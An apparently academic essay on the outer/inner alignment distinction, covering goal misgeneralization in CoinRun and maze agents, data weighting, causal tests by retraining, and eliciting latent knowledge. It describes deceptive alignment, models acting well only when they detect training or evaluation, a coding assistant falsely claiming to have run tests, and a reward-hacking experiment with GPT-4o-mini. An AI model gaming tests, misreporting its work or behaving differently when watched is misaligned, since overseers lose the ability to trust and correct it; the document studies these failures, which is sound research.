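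A fully optimized policy is the best one on the training distribution, and without generalization error it is also the best on the deployment distribution. Outer alignment, which now concerns only the reward function, then ensures that this policy behaves well, but only if outer alignment means that high-scoring policies are good. In the comments, Wentworth stated the converse, that good policies get high reward, but a reward function that gave every policy the same reward would meet that requirement. Hubinger's version requires all optimal models to be aligned, which is the direction the proof needs.

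The revision is an improvement because it classifies the missing blue exits separately, as a generalization error. Hubinger agreed that such errors can occur without a mesa-optimizer, and said that outer and inner alignment don't cover all alignment problems. But the formula doesn't assign responsibility for a generalization error. The error depends both on which training situations the designers chose and on the learning method's inductive bias, which affects which of the policies that fit those situations is learned.

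### How frequency can stand in for reward

Even with three terms, the formula assumes that one can tell a fault in the reward from a fault in the data. When training maximizes an average, this can be impossible. Let p(s) be the share of training episodes of kind s, and let R(π, s) be the reward that policy π earns in them. The average is

J(π) = Σ_s p(s) R(π, s)

and only the product of p(s) and R(π, s) enters it. Sampling one kind of episode twice as often, relative to the others, therefore has the same effect on the ranking of policies as doubling every reward in episodes of that kind.

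Suppose that most training mazes have red exits and a few have blue ones. The intended policy checks that an object really is an exit, which costs it a little time in the common mazes. It scores 0.98 there and 1 in the rare ones. A proxy policy runs straight to anything red and scores 1 in the common mazes and 0 in the rare ones. If the rare mazes have share p, the averages are

intended: 0.98(1 − p) + p
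proxy: 1 − p

The intended policy does better than the proxy only if p is greater than 0.02/1.02, or about 2 percent. At 1 percent the proxy does better, and the designers can reverse this in two ways.

| Training set-up | Intended policy | Proxy policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rare maze for every 99 common ones | 0.9802 | 0.9900 |
| 2 rare mazes for every 99 common ones | 0.9804 | 0.9802 |
| 1 rare maze for every 99 common ones, with its reward doubled | 0.9902 | 0.9900 |

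The last two rows differ only by a factor of 1.01, which doesn't affect the ranking. Saying that the data contained too few rare mazes describes the same fault as saying that the reward gave them too little weight. No further fact about the objective can show whether that fault is a data problem or outer misalignment.

The two descriptions are interchangeable only within limits. If blue exits never appear, p is zero, and no finite reward can make up for that. Changing how often a kind of maze appears also can't fix a reward that ranks behaviours wrongly within that kind of maze, as the reward for touching red does. The reward alone therefore determines how behaviours rank in a given situation, while the reward and the data together determine how much each situation matters relative to others.

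The example also assumes that the model can't combine the two policies. A model that recognized each kind of maze and ran straight for red only in the common ones would score 1 in both and would be optimal at any frequency above zero. Wentworth thought that real learners often face trade-offs like the one in the example, because their inductive biases lead them to treat many different inputs as the same.

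### Where the equivalence breaks down

In reinforcement learning, the policy influences its own data. In the maze experiments of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a program samples the layouts, and the policy then gathers experience inside them. The designers can make a layout twice as common without changing what is rewarded within it. Doubling the reward in one corner of the maze gives the agent a new incentive to go there, but has no effect if the agent never reaches the corner, whereas starting some episodes there would. Doubling frequency and doubling reward are therefore equivalent for whole episodes that the designers choose, but not for states that the policy reaches through its own actions.

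Weighting examples also affects real networks less than the formula suggests. In importance weighting, engineers multiply the loss on some examples by a constant to make them count for more. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this affects deep networks early in training, but the effect shrinks over repeated passes through the data as long as the network can separate the training examples. L2 regularization (which penalizes large parameters) and batch normalization restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account based on the implicit bias of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. A small re-test, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found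 the same fading in image classifiers.

Intuitively, a network that already fits every example probably has little to gain from fitting some of them more closely, but it may not yet fit new ones. A team with ten rare mazes may therefore gain more from collecting ten new ones than from doubling the weight on those it has, although the formula for the average treats the two alike. The evidence on weights comes from classifiers, so it is uncertain how far it applies to agents that gather their own data.

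When optimization is incomplete, training can also fail to correct bad behavior in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on it by the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it can return a policy that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give its probability. In experiments with a mouse in a maze, standard training avoided the problem only when at least about 1 to 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, depending on the task.

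This has an awkward consequence for Wentworth's original definition. Suppose every deployment level has at least a tiny chance of appearing in training, and the policy can see the whole level. Any exactly optimal policy then pursues the true goal in all of them, so a mouse that ignores the cheese results from imperfect optimization, and the failure is inner. If the levels that distinguish the true goal from the mouse's goal never appear in training, the same mouse is optimal and the failure is outer. Raising the share of these levels from zero to one in a million therefore changes the failure's label, even though the trained mouse would almost always be the same. In both cases the practical advice is to add more of these levels.

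### Whether the designers could have known

Ngo's objection leads to a stronger claim than Wentworth's original one, namely that any misgeneralization is a failure to specify enough data. This may mean that some additional data would have prevented the failure, which is true of a great many failures but is of little use to an engineer, since after an accident one can nearly always imagine having trained on that situation. It may also mean that the designers could have known which data to add, which is a reasonable basis for saying that the specification was at fault.

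The CoinRun agent that learned to run to the end of the level meets both conditions. Anyone who looked at the level generator could have noticed where it put the coin. The designers chose that placement, and they could have supplied the missing data by moving the coin.

Often the training record contains no such hint. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary tests leave out. They found this in computer vision,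 medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

They contrasted this with structural failures, where the intended model isn't optimal in training at all. For example, some image classifiers for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. A mark can reflect something the doctor knows that the image doesn't show, so the model that predicts best on the training data has to use it, even though the marks will be absent when the model makes the diagnosis. More images from the same clinics would only reinforce the model's reliance on the marks. The example with red and blue exits has a structural fault whenever fewer than about 2 percent of the mazes have blue exits, even if none do, because checking slightly reduces the intended policy's reward. If checking didn't reduce the reward, the two policies would tie in training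 without blue exits, and the pipeline would be underspecified.

Wentworth's definition classes both underspecification and structural faults as outer alignment failures, which hides a useful difference. If the pipeline is underspecified, a good model is already among the best-scoring ones, and another seed or a better inductive bias may find it with the same reward and data. If the fault is structural, better optimization makes the result worse. Retraining with several seeds can partly distinguish the two, because variation between the runs points to underspecification. If every run fails in the same way, that is weaker evidence of a structural fault, because the runs may share an inductive bias towards the same wrong answer.

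Designers can sometimes find the missing situations without knowing them in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy has the most regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score. In the example with red and blue exits, the intended policy's largest regret is 0.02 and the proxy's is 1, so training to minimize the largest regret favours the intended policy however rare the blue exits are. They proved that any policy that nearly minimizes the largest regret is also nearly optimal under every distribution over the available levels. Designers do not have to guess the proxy goal, but they must be able to generate the levels that reveal it and reward the right behaviour in them. The practical versions of the method fell short of the guarantee and sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

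### Broader data for language models

A maze generator has a list of settings that engineers can vary. Developers of self-driving cars similarly test combinations of weather, road type and other drivers' behaviour. *Coverage driven alignment*, a 2026 post, suggests doing the same for language models. Such a list gives a standard for blame, because a team that never tested roundabouts in the rain can see the gap in its own table. But this standard doesn't cover dimensions that nobody thought to list.

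*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post from January 2026, proposes extending the training data in two ways. One is to include more types of decision, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to run the world. The other is to vary the surrounding details, so that the model doesn't tie good behaviour to one kind of prompt. The author, who used to train networks to recognize objects, compares this to teaching a network about forks. If the training data contains forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls into a gap, and the network will recognize it reliably only if it has learned, as a person would, that tines and a handle make a fork. The author thinks it very optimistic to expect alignment to generalize that well. A fork with two tines is outside the range of the training data, and the network is quite likely to get it wrong even if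 the material and lighting are familiar.

In the discussion, a reader asked which dimensions matter for a language model and how anyone would identify them. The author said he didn't know and didn't think anyone else did. As an example, he said a network may represent both honesty in general and honesty when someone can check, and training on honest answers could mostly strengthen the latter. If he is right, the designers of today's language models often can't know which data are missing, so saying they had "not enough data" doesn't identify a mistake they made.

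Early results don't suggest that more data on the right subject is enough. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well. The model improved on questions close to those documents but not on more realistic tests of agents. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic filled a gap in a different way. They first trained two models on different written specifications, then trained both on the same examples of preferences about cheese. One specification explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American ones. Each model generalized to the value in its own specification. The researchers resolved an ambiguity in the examples by supplying the reason behind them, without adding a situation in which the two values conflict. Although this is a toy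 case, it is evidence against treating every gap as a shortage of situations.

### Failures that added data cannot prevent

For some failures, even the weaker reading of the claim is false, and no added data would have helped. One case is the policy that behaves well only on inputs tagged with a 0, the tag that marks training. Any example the designers add becomes a training input, so it is tagged with a 0 and the policy handles it perfectly. The commenter who proposed this case said that the tags amount to replacing "Be aligned" with "Be aligned during training". Under Wentworth's definition this is an outer failure, yet neither a better reward nor more data can rule the policy out. The designers have to stop the model from detecting the tag or use a learning method that tends to ignore it. Many learning methods might ignore a useless tag anyway, so a bad outcome is possible but not inevitable.

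Real models have no such tag, but other cues may serve the same purpose. A test scenario can look artificial, and a model that detects this may behave well only under test. A reader of the January post believed that Anthropic had already tried much the same broadening with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at recognizing evaluations. The post's author conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired, but hoped that more varied contexts would help. This exchange between forum users is not a controlled result, but it describes one way that more data could teach a model what training looks like. The problem is worst for decisions that designers can't stage realistically, such as whether to take a real opportunity to seize power.

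Training data can also be unavailable because nobody can label them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system trained to answer questions honestly, including questions whose answers its developers can't observe. For example, a model might be trained to judge whether code is correct, with an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The engineer is always right about simple code. An honest model reports its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what the engineer would conclude. The two give the same answers on all the training data and differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see.

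Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the honest model and the simulator earn equal reward in training, so a training strategy indifferent between equally capable agents may produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is a simulator, because agreeing with the mistakes earns more reward than honesty. These two cases correspond to the two kinds of fault that D'Amour and colleagues distinguished.

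Together, the theorems show that if the designers try to fill the gap by adding the difficult code, the engineer will mislabel some of it. If those errors follow a pattern, a failure that was only possible becomes certain. The designers need a better evaluator first, so this is a fault in the specification in the ordinary sense, even though the visible symptom is missing data. The theorems cover only strategies that judge an agent by its behaviour alone and have no preference among equally capable agents, so a learning method with a bias towards honesty, or feedback based on the model's internal workings, could still succeed.

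## Finding the cause by changing the reward, the data or the training method

Engineers can sometimes test whether better feedback or broader data would have prevented a failure by changing one of the two, retraining the model and checking whether the failure returns. Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposed a causal definition of the split, based on this kind of test instead of re-scoring the failure under the original reward function.

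### Counting the corrections

Under the causal definition, a failure is outer if its main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if its main cause was inductive biases. Both influence everything a policy does, so Ngo suggested measuring how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if a few examples with easily corrected rewards had a large effect. It is clearly inner if the learning method favours the misbehaviour so strongly that changing even many rewards would hardly help. He expected more outer failures where deployment resembles training, and more inner ones where it is very different.

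The boundary moves as techniques improve. Training currently rewards what a policy does. If researchers learn to reward or penalize its internal activations as well, they will be able to correct failures they can't correct now, and those failures will become outer. Ngo regards this as an advantage, since a failure that people can see how to correct is closer to being fixed. But the label then depends on the designers' tools as well as on the model.

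To apply the definition, an engineer first chooses a set of test situations and a rule for what counts as a failure, and measures how often the original model fails. She then corrects some of the rewards and trains a new model with the same training situations, network, learning algorithm and length of training. The drop in the failure rate is the effect of the correction. She tests changes to the data and to the training method in the same way, in separate runs. She has to train each version with several random seeds so that she doesn't mistake chance differences between models for effects of the change. To place a failure on Ngo's scale, she also needs a series of reward runs, each with more rewards corrected than the last.

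If every evaluation in training was correct, as in one of the cases that Friedl and colleagues analyse, the engineer has no rewards to correct and can only change the data or the training method.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In one such case, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game CoinRun. The character starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it in a random reachable place instead, the agents generally still ran to the right-hand end.

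They then varied the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They counted separately how often an agent died or got stuck, so that they wouldn't mistake a clumsier agent for a better aligned one. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

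A similar repair was less effective in a maze where the agent, a mouse, has to reach cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of new data a repair needs therefore depends on the task and the learner as well as the size of the gap.

The CoinRun failure should be clearly inner on Ngo's scale, since none of the rewards was wrong. But the repair moves the coin in only about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, and one could describe it as a change to the training rewards, because running to the end of those levels no longer earns anything by itself. On that description, a few changed examples had a large effect, which would make the failure outer. To rule this out, the definition has to count only changes to the scores of situations that were already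 in training, which excludes moving a coin because that creates a new situation.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so measuring the failure takes care. In a later study named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The agent's small lead may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their original agent scored almost the same as before. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline, but their agents missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, so those agents may not have ignored it completely. Engineers testing a repair should compare the agent's score with such a baseline rather than with zero.

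The 2023 study also describes an agent that learned to go for the coin through further training in the test levels, where it received no reward information. This result doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data, because the new method also gave the agent new situations to learn from.

### Looking for the learned goal

Ngo also stated the causal definition in terms of goals. He defines a goal as a network's internal representation of some feature of outcomes, where the representation correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. After controlling for other features, this correlation remains strong for a final goal but becomes much weaker for an instrumental goal, because the policy values the instrumental goal mainly as a means to something else. Misaligned final goals are an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards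 could have prevented them. A policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

The CoinRun agent shows how hard it can be to say which goal a policy has. It consists of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Using 950 images from the game, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level and that a visible coin made no significant difference to them. This suggests that the goal is to reach the end wall. When they let the character pass through the wall, the critic gave its highest values just before it, but the actor carried on in all 114 runs that got that far, which fits the goal of moving right.

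One can reply that only the actor counts as the policy. But then applying Ngo's definition requires evidence that the actor itself estimates the value of outcomes, at least implicitly, and these experiments don't provide any. An engineer can still change the rewards and observe the effect on behaviour, but this tests the behavioural definition, not the one based on goals.

Ngo expects very capable policies to have strong inductive biases towards misaligned goals. One reason he gives is that policies with many different misaligned goals could earn as much reward as an aligned policy by acting deceptively. Another is that a policy which handles many tasks could extend its goals to very new tasks in many ways, and its designers would have little control over how it does so. Both are reasons to think that rewards may fail to rule out misaligned goals, which is a weaker claim than that policies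 are biased towards them. He adds that small differences from human preferences could lead a policy to adopt harmful intermediate aims, but this concerns how much damage a misaligned goal would do, not how likely training is to produce one.

Experiments can measure such a bias directly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Neither the reward nor the data favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the learning method.

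### Longer episodes, and a forest with no test phase

Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the training episodes in a game they call Monster Gridworld. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which each destroy one monster but are useless once the monsters are gone. Agents that trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, and they got fewer apples than agents that had trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes almost eliminated the difference.

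The reward rule was the same throughout, so the failure is inner if outer failures require incorrect rewards. Unlike the CoinRun agents, the agents trained on short episodes had the information they needed to tell the goals apart, since they had earned reward for apples and never for shields, but they had had very little practice without monsters. Their failure was also partial, because their behaviour in the long tests fell between the intended policy and a constant preference for shields. Lengthening the episodes also increased the number of steps per training batch, since every batch contained 32 episodes, although all the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, until their performance had levelled off.

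Ngo's goal-based version refers to modifying the rewards, not only to correcting them. A small penalty for picking up a shield when no monsters are left might have fixed the problem if the agents met that situation often enough. A penalty for all shield pickups might have reduced it, at the risk of more collisions. The original reward contained no mistake, but a modified one could have prevented the failure. If "outer" covers every failure that some modified reward could have prevented, it includes many failures in which the reward was correct.

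The tree-chopping agent never stops learning, which raises a different problem. In its gridworld, the chance that a new tree appears depends on the number of trees standing, n:

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

With nine trees the chance of regrowth is about 0.29, and with one tree it is about 0.09. With none it falls to r_min, which the experimenters set at one in a million. This is why the agent, after felling every tree, got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the last few alone. When the experimenters set r_min to zero, the trees never came back, so the agent could not recover.

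Using the causal method here means choosing a moment just before the felling and asking which change to the agent's earlier experience would have prevented it. Some early practice on nearly bare plots is an obvious candidate, which would make the failure inner. Ngo has another version for policies that keep learning, in which a failure is outer if better feedback during deployment could have changed the policy's goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. A penalty for felling the last trees might have done so. He doesn't say whether "quickly" means 10 learning steps or 100,000, because he thinks of the concept as a spectrum.

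Some parts of a training run are hard to assign to either side of the split. The agent that followed an anti-expert had never received a reward for following its partner, but its training included an additional loss for predicting where the partner was. If removing this loss cured the failure, one could blame the specification, because the loss was part of what training scored, or inductive bias, because the loss only affected what the network learned to represent. Shah and colleagues discuss a wider range of partners as a repair, but this would change the data and would not settle which explanation is right.

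### Changing only the training method

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods on three maze tasks while keeping the reward and the level generator fixed. In one task, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to go to the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests and may learn to collect more keys than it needs. An agent is penalized for pursuing the proxy only in the rare levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, such as those with the cheese away from the corner.

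The standard method, domain randomization, draws fresh levels from the generator, so distinguishing levels are as rare in training as they are in the generator. The other methods keep a store of 4,096 levels. A program generates new levels, runs the current policy on them and estimates its regret on each. The levels with the highest regret are kept, and the policy trains on these. A mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so such levels stay in the store and are used repeatedly. Once the mouse has learned to find the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and others replace them. A more elaborate method, ACCEL, also alters copies of stored levels, such as by moving walls, so one rare level can produce many similar ones.

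Selecting the levels with the lowest scores would be simpler but doesn't work. When the experimenters tried it in the corner task, usually about 80 percent of the stored levels were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can score in these mazes, so they have zero regret and the agent can't learn anything from them.

In the corner task, standard training needed about 10 percent of the levels to be distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 percent. ACCEL did well in every task, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000, as long as it used the exact best possible score to calculate regret. When it used an estimate based on the best score so far, it did worse than standard training in the task with keys and chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates of regret there were unreliable.

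These experiments changed the training method and kept the reward and the generator the same. But the methods work by changing which levels the policy trains on, so they could equally be called changes to the data. The regret-based methods also took about twice as much computing time, because the agent played extra levels to estimate regret, although every method updated the policy on the same number of steps.

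Two more experiments on the dish task kept the mix of levels the same. The first extended standard training. When one level in a thousand was a distinguishing level, the failure gradually disappeared after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The second experiment changed how the maze appears to the agent. The agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object, and the main experiments had used six identical grids for the dish and one for the cheese. With only one grid for the dish, even standard training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. The five extra grids added no information but made the agent much more likely to learn the wrong goal, which is strong evidence that inductive bias contributed to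 the failure.

A larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on more than 250 new environments. It frames the problem as predicting how an agent will behave in new environments from how it was trained, including when training has several stages. Reliable predictions would make some retraining unnecessary.

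### When either repair would have worked

The dish task also illustrates an objection Shah raised when he discussed his quiz. He thought that asking for the main cause improved intuitive thinking about failures but was hard to make precise, because there is often no single root cause. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, engineers could stop the mouse from chasing the dish by raising the share to one in a hundred or by training for longer. Drawing the dish once instead of six times would also help a good deal. These changes all leave the reward alone, so the failure is still inner, but the results give no reason to pick one of them as the cause.

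When more than one change fixes a failure and one of those changes corrects the feedback, it is unclear whether to call the failure outer or inner misalignment. For example, a coding assistant might sometimes claim to have tested code it never ran. During training, reviewers approved some of these claims, and the tasks included only short programs. Engineers train four versions of the assistant and give each the same test tasks.

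| Training run | Failures in the test |
|---|---|
| Original labels and data | 40% |
| Corrected labels only | 10% |
| Broader data only | 10% |
| Corrected labels and broader data | 2% |

Whether the engineers correct the labels or broaden the data first, the first fix lowers the failure rate by 30 points and the second lowers it by another 8. Either fix alone would have prevented most of the failures. The effect of correcting the labels suggests that the failures are outer, but the equal effect of broadening the data suggests that they are inner.

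The reason is that the two repairs overlap. Suppose neither repair causes new failures, and together they fix exactly the tasks that at least one fixes alone. The original model fails 40 of every 100 test tasks. Of these 40, either repair alone then fixes 22, only the corrected labels fix 8, only the broader data fixes 8, and 2 fail in every version. Those 22 failures required both the wrong labels and the narrow data, so neither fault is the root cause.

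One can still divide the credit between the repairs by a rule. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over the two possible orders, gives each repair 19 points. The order matters less if the effects are counted as ratios, since each repair divides the failure rate by 4 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second. But someone has to choose the rule, and neither rule gives a reason to call the failure outer rather than inner.

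The objection is weaker when one repair has a much larger effect than the other. If broader data alone had left the rate at 38 percent, and both repairs together had reduced it to 9, the corrected labels would account for 29 or 30 points whichever repair came first, and "outer" would be a fair summary.

Even in the balanced case, the four runs help the engineers choose a repair. Either repair alone removes three quarters of the failures, so a team that can't afford to relabel its data can broaden the data instead, but getting the failure rate down to 2 percent takes both repairs. Runs like these can also rule out an explanation. If correcting every wrong label had left the rate at 40 percent, the labels would still have been wrong, but their errors would not have been necessary for the failures. These conclusions are specific to the assistant's training set-up and test tasks, and a low failure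 rate could also mean that the model now fails in ways the test doesn't catch.

### Estimating the effect of single examples

To avoid a retraining run for every possible correction, Ngo suggested techniques that assign responsibility for a model's outputs to particular training examples. Researchers call this data attribution. One such technique, influence functions, uses calculus to estimate the effect of retraining. Let θ be the trained parameters, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, and m(θ) some measure of misbehaviour, such as the probability that a language model gives a certain harmful answer. If θ minimizes the training loss and z receives a small extra weight ε, the misbehaviour changes at the rate

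dm/dε = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An example has a large influence if giving it more weight would move the parameters in a direction that affects the misbehaviour. H accounts for how much that movement would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Correcting a label is equivalent to removing the mislabelled example and adding the corrected one, so the estimated effect is the difference between the terms for those two examples.

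A large influence doesn't show that a label was wrong. In CoinRun, the habit of running to the end presumably comes from the ordinary levels with the coin at the end, and every reward in those levels was correct. Someone still has to judge whether the feedback on the influential examples was right. The formula can also score an example the engineers write themselves, which lets them check a proposed addition to the data, but they have to think of the addition first.

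The estimates are least reliable when a repair involves many examples. The formula describes small changes around a minimum of the loss, and the training of a large network often stops before reaching one. Adding up the influence of single examples also misses overlaps, such as two sets of wrong labels that would each have been enough to cause the failure. In reinforcement learning, changing the reward changes how the agent acts and therefore what data it collects, which the formula leaves out. Engineers can use attribution to shortlist suspect examples, but they should correct those examples and retrain before relying on the result.

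### What a full set of runs costs

Small agents take little compute to retrain. Langosco and colleagues used about 30 GPU hours per run, so comparing four versions with five seeds each would take about 600 GPU hours. Each maze run by Abdel Sadek and colleagues took 40 to 110 minutes on a single, newer GPU, and their experiments used about 3,900 GPU hours in total.

For a large language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), the same twenty runs would cost roughly $175 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one run needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one run takes about 4.4 million GPU hours, or roughly $9 million at $2 an hour. The $175 million excludes a series of runs with more and more corrected labels.

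Engineers can save most of this by repeating only the stage of training they suspect, or by experimenting on a smaller model. But repeating one stage can't reveal a cause in an earlier one, and a smaller model may have different inductive biases. When the examples that shape the behaviour are in the prompt, no retraining is necessary. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of requesting the values of two unknown variables and then evaluating an expression. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher first requested the value of 6, although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. An engineer could add an example with no unknowns, reword the instructions, or do both, and compare these three versions with the original on hundreds of expressions.

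## Deciding whether feedback must reward good reasons or only good outputs

To retrain a model with corrected feedback, someone has to know which feedback was wrong. For the deceptive system in the pull-request quiz, which feedback was wrong depends on whether feedback should be based only on what a model does or also on why it does it.

### Two meanings of good feedback

In discussing the quiz, Shah considered a test that, like the training-only definition, uses only what happened in training. Under this test, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the model generalized badly.

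"Good feedback" has at least two meanings. On the *outputs reading*, good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones. On the *reasons reading*, it rewards good outputs only if the model chose them for the right reasons.

If feedback only has to reward good outputs, both scenarios in the quiz are inner failures. If it must reward good reasons, Scenario 2 is an outer failure and Scenario 1 is ambiguous, because nobody has described the system's motives. Neither reading gives the popular pair of answers, "outer" for Scenario 1 and "inner" for Scenario 2.

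If feedback must reward good reasons, we also need a standard for which reasons are good. Suppose the system in Scenario 1 never meant to deceive anyone and simply wanted people to click "merge". If any honest motive is good enough, the feedback was good and the failure is inner. But the failure is outer if the system had to be trying to help, because every click then rewarded the wrong motive. Under this stricter standard, even CoinRun, the usual example of an inner failure, becomes an outer one, because the agent was rewarded for a good result it reached while pursuing the wrong goal.

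Shah suggested that, for tasks with a precise formal definition, good feedback might have to catch every problem that someone could credibly demonstrate to a checker with limited computing time. On that reading, programmers who approve a security hole have made a mistake only if someone could have shown it to them.

### Byrnes's objection and Shah's reply

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the split for training that scores only a model's external behaviour. He classed both scenarios as inner alignment problems because training never rewarded the system for acting against the programmers' intentions. But he thought this kind of training was almost certainly a terrible plan. He argued that researchers should be discussing training that also has some access to the model's thoughts and motives, and that "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful for such training.

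Shah replied that Byrnes was using the reading on which feedback only has to reward good outputs, and that the split can extend to the other kind of training if we ask whether the feedback encourages the right actions for the right reasons. He objected that neither version sorts failures usefully, because most real failures will be mixtures of outer and inner. To sort them, someone would have to decide how many pieces of bad feedback make a failure outer.

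Shah is right that the extended split is meaningful, provided someone can define and detect good reasons. But it makes the inner category much smaller. A deceptively aligned model has bad reasons for behaving well in training, so deceptive alignment, which Hubinger classed as always an inner failure, becomes always an outer one. Inner failures then occur only in models that acted for good reasons throughout training and went wrong afterwards, perhaps because their wish to help depended on some feature of the training situations. Byrnes's objection is fair to the extent that most people have a different division in mind.

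### Where eliciting latent knowledge belongs

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report truthfully what it knows, including things its overseers can't check. Suppose the programmers could ask the pull-request system why it had written a request and rely on the answer. In Scenario 2 they would learn about the planned farms and withhold the reward. On the reasons reading, this improves the feedback, so work on such a method is outer alignment. On the outputs reading, the feedback on those useful requests needed no improvement, and the method is a way to find out what goal the model has learned, which people traditionally count as inner alignment. Shah pointed out that calling this research outer alignment requires something like the first move.

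The two readings agree more when the question is about the code rather than the motive. Approving a request that contains a hidden security hole is a mistake on both readings, and a truthful answer about the hole would prevent that mistake.

The two readings also classify failures differently when a model is trained to answer truthfully. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but training produces the evaluator simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe, which tries only to match the evaluator, instead of an honest model. If the simulator later repeats the evaluator's errors on harder questions, the failure is inner on the outputs reading. It is outer on the reasons reading, because the evaluator rewarded correct answers that the model gave for the wrong reason. If the evaluator approves wrong answers in training, the feedback is bad on both readings.

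### Correct answers that taught a model to game

Scenario 2 is hypothetical, but a small experiment has shown that a model can learn bad behaviour from answers that are all correct. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. The model could solve the problem properly and fail the wrong test, or game the task by tailoring its program to pass that test.

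The experimenters used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that encouraged the model to pass the tests even if the tests were wrong. With this prompt, the model gamed 28 percent of the problems. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to filter out any remaining gaming. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three bad answers that the filter had missed, leaving 146 examples.

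GPT-4o-mini gamed less after it was fine-tuned on these honest answers with the system prompt that encouraged gaming still in place. In a separate run, fine-tuning on the same answers without that prompt made the model game significantly more than before on new problems drawn from the same source.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer, which was part of the training data, probably explains this. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one of them was wrong. In some, the model considered tailoring its program to the tests and then solved the problem honestly. Training on such passages without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests when nobody had asked it to. It also taught the model to end with an honest answer, but this apparently had less effect.

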